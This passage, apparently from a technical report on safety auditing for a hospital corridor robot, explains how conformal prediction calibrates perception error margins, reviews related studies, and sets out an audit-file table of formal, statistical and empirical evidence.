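The 0.3 m in the example contract was a guess. Conformal prediction replaces such guesses with a margin measured on data that the model did not train on. The auditor collects $N$ cases, works out how large a margin each one would have needed, and sorts these from smallest to largest. The margin to use is number

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

in the list, where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. It will be large enough for a new case with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 cases and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 95. For $\alpha=0.0001$, the auditor needs at least 9,999 cases, because with fewer, $k$ exceeds $N$ and the margin is infinite.

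The method makes no assumption about how errors are distributed, but the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Successive frames of a video are not exchangeable. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) describes a common workaround, which calibrates each of $T$ time steps separately at the stricter level $\alpha/T$. For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, this again requires 9,999 recorded runs. If the auditor treats each run as one case and records only its worst error, 99 runs are enough.

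Geng and colleagues reduce the margins by letting them depend on the system's state. They divide the possible states into regions, calibrate a margin for each, and use the margins to calculate which states the system could reach. On a simulated car that climbs a hill and on a small racing car, this gave much tighter results than margins that vary only with time. In the corridor, people who overlap in the picture could have a wider margin than people who stand alone.

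Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, applied conformal prediction to a four-legged robot walking among chairs. For each of about 400 calibration rooms, they calculated how much a detector's boxes had to grow to contain every chair, even from the worst of a fixed set of viewpoints. They used the worst viewpoint because changing the margins changes the robot's routes, and an average over the old routes would give too little weight to viewpoints on the new ones.

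For 85% confidence, each side of a box had to move outwards by 0.73 m. Averaging over viewpoints instead made 0.02 m seem enough. In 30 real room layouts, the robot with the larger margin was safe in 90% of trials, while the robot with the smaller one hit a chair in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the promised 85%, since the true safety rate with the larger margin could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%, but the larger margin was clearly safer than the smaller one.

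Safety margins are harder to apply to people in a corridor than to chairs. Adding 0.73 m to the one-metre rule would prevent the robot from passing anyone in a corridor 2.4 m wide. Dixit and colleagues' robot soon recovers most of the space lost to its margin, because it treats a spot as free once any view shows it to be free. But a nurse can walk into that spot a moment later, and Dixit and colleagues limit their guarantee to obstacles that don't move.

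Conformal prediction can produce a set of possible situations instead of a margin. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) allows an action only if it is safe in every situation in the set. If the set contains both "one person at 1.6 m" and "two people, the nearer at 0.8 m", the robot's action has to be safe in both cases. This would suit a slot that may hold two people. In a case study of an aircraft taxiing by camera, the method made unsafe states less likely than a safety check that treated the perception system's output as correct.

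Sometimes no action is safe in every situation, and the system needs a fallback, such as handing control to a person. Scarbro and colleagues also prove a limit on the risk of a whole journey, but only if perception is perfect and the system never needs this fallback. For imperfect perception, they aim for a weaker guarantee about single actions. Even that would follow directly only if the calibration data came from the situations the robot meets while the safety check is controlling it.

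A preprint search in December 2026 found no work applying conformal prediction to slots, and none of the monitors or contracts above uses slots. *Lost in the Slots* (November 2026) still leaves video and robots to future work.

The method itself would carry over easily. For each recorded run, an auditor could compute

$$U=\max_t\Bigl(\min_{i:\,\hat p(s_i)}\hat d(s_i)-d_t\Bigr)$$

where $d_t$ is the true distance to the nearest person at time $t$, and the inner minimum is the smallest distance the checker reads from any slot classified as a person. $U$ is the largest amount by which the checker overestimates the distance to the nearest person. Splitting a person usually doesn't raise it, but merging two people can. If the only person in view has no such slot, $U$ is infinite. A model that loses someone in this way in 5% of runs cannot support a 99% claim with any finite margin.

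### The audit file for the corridor robot

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence about robot safety into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, and warns against treating success at a task as evidence of safety. An audit file should label each entry as one of these three types. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for verifying systems with learned parts, generates reports that could serve as an example, including one with the result "Minimum 91.55% Correctness with 99.80% Confidence". A statistical entry for the corridor robot should also state a rate, a confidence and the test conditions.

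| Item | Evidence in the file | Finding that makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The corridors, lighting, speeds, uniforms and largest number of people that the claim covers | The robot drives in conditions outside the list |
| Specification (formal) | The formula, a plain translation and test scenes with known answers | The formula passes a scene in which a person is too close |
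| Proof (formal) | A machine-checked proof that covers braking and all errors up to the stated margins | A counterexample, or a measured margin larger than the one in the proof |
| Coverage (statistical) | Missed alarms in separate, labelled encounters, with results for wheelchairs, crutches, children and people on the floor | More misses than the claim allows, or too few encounters with one of these groups |
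| Merging, splitting and identity (statistical) | Counts from footage of people in matching uniforms who stand close together and pass behind trolleys | Errors above the limit for any rule that counts people or follows one person |
| Readouts (statistical) | Distance errors for people alone, in pairs, and with and without trolleys | Errors that exceed the margin when people come close together |
| Forecasts (statistical) | Predicted and actual positions of people who stop, turn or step out of doorways | People leave the predicted region more often than the claim allows |
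| Margins (statistical) | Calibration runs recorded with the final software and planner | An infinite margin, one too wide for the corridor, or data from an older version |
| Monitor and fallback (empirical) | Deliberate splits, disappearances, jumps and steady merges, with measured stopping distances | A missed fault that the fallback does not catch either, or a stop that comes too late |
| Changes (empirical) | Version numbers, and a list of changes that require new tests | An untested change to the model, the camera or the uniforms |

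The coverage item probably takes the most work. A hospital that allows a serious slot error in one trip in 2,000 needs about 6,000 independent trips without such an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is within that limit. At 40 trips a day, this takes five months, and any change to the slot model during that time restarts the count.

The results can also go out of date even if the robot doesn't change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an autonomous car's long record of safe driving may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Hospital staff may likewise step aside for a robot in its first month and walk straight at it by the sixth, so the auditor has to keep measuring how people move around it.
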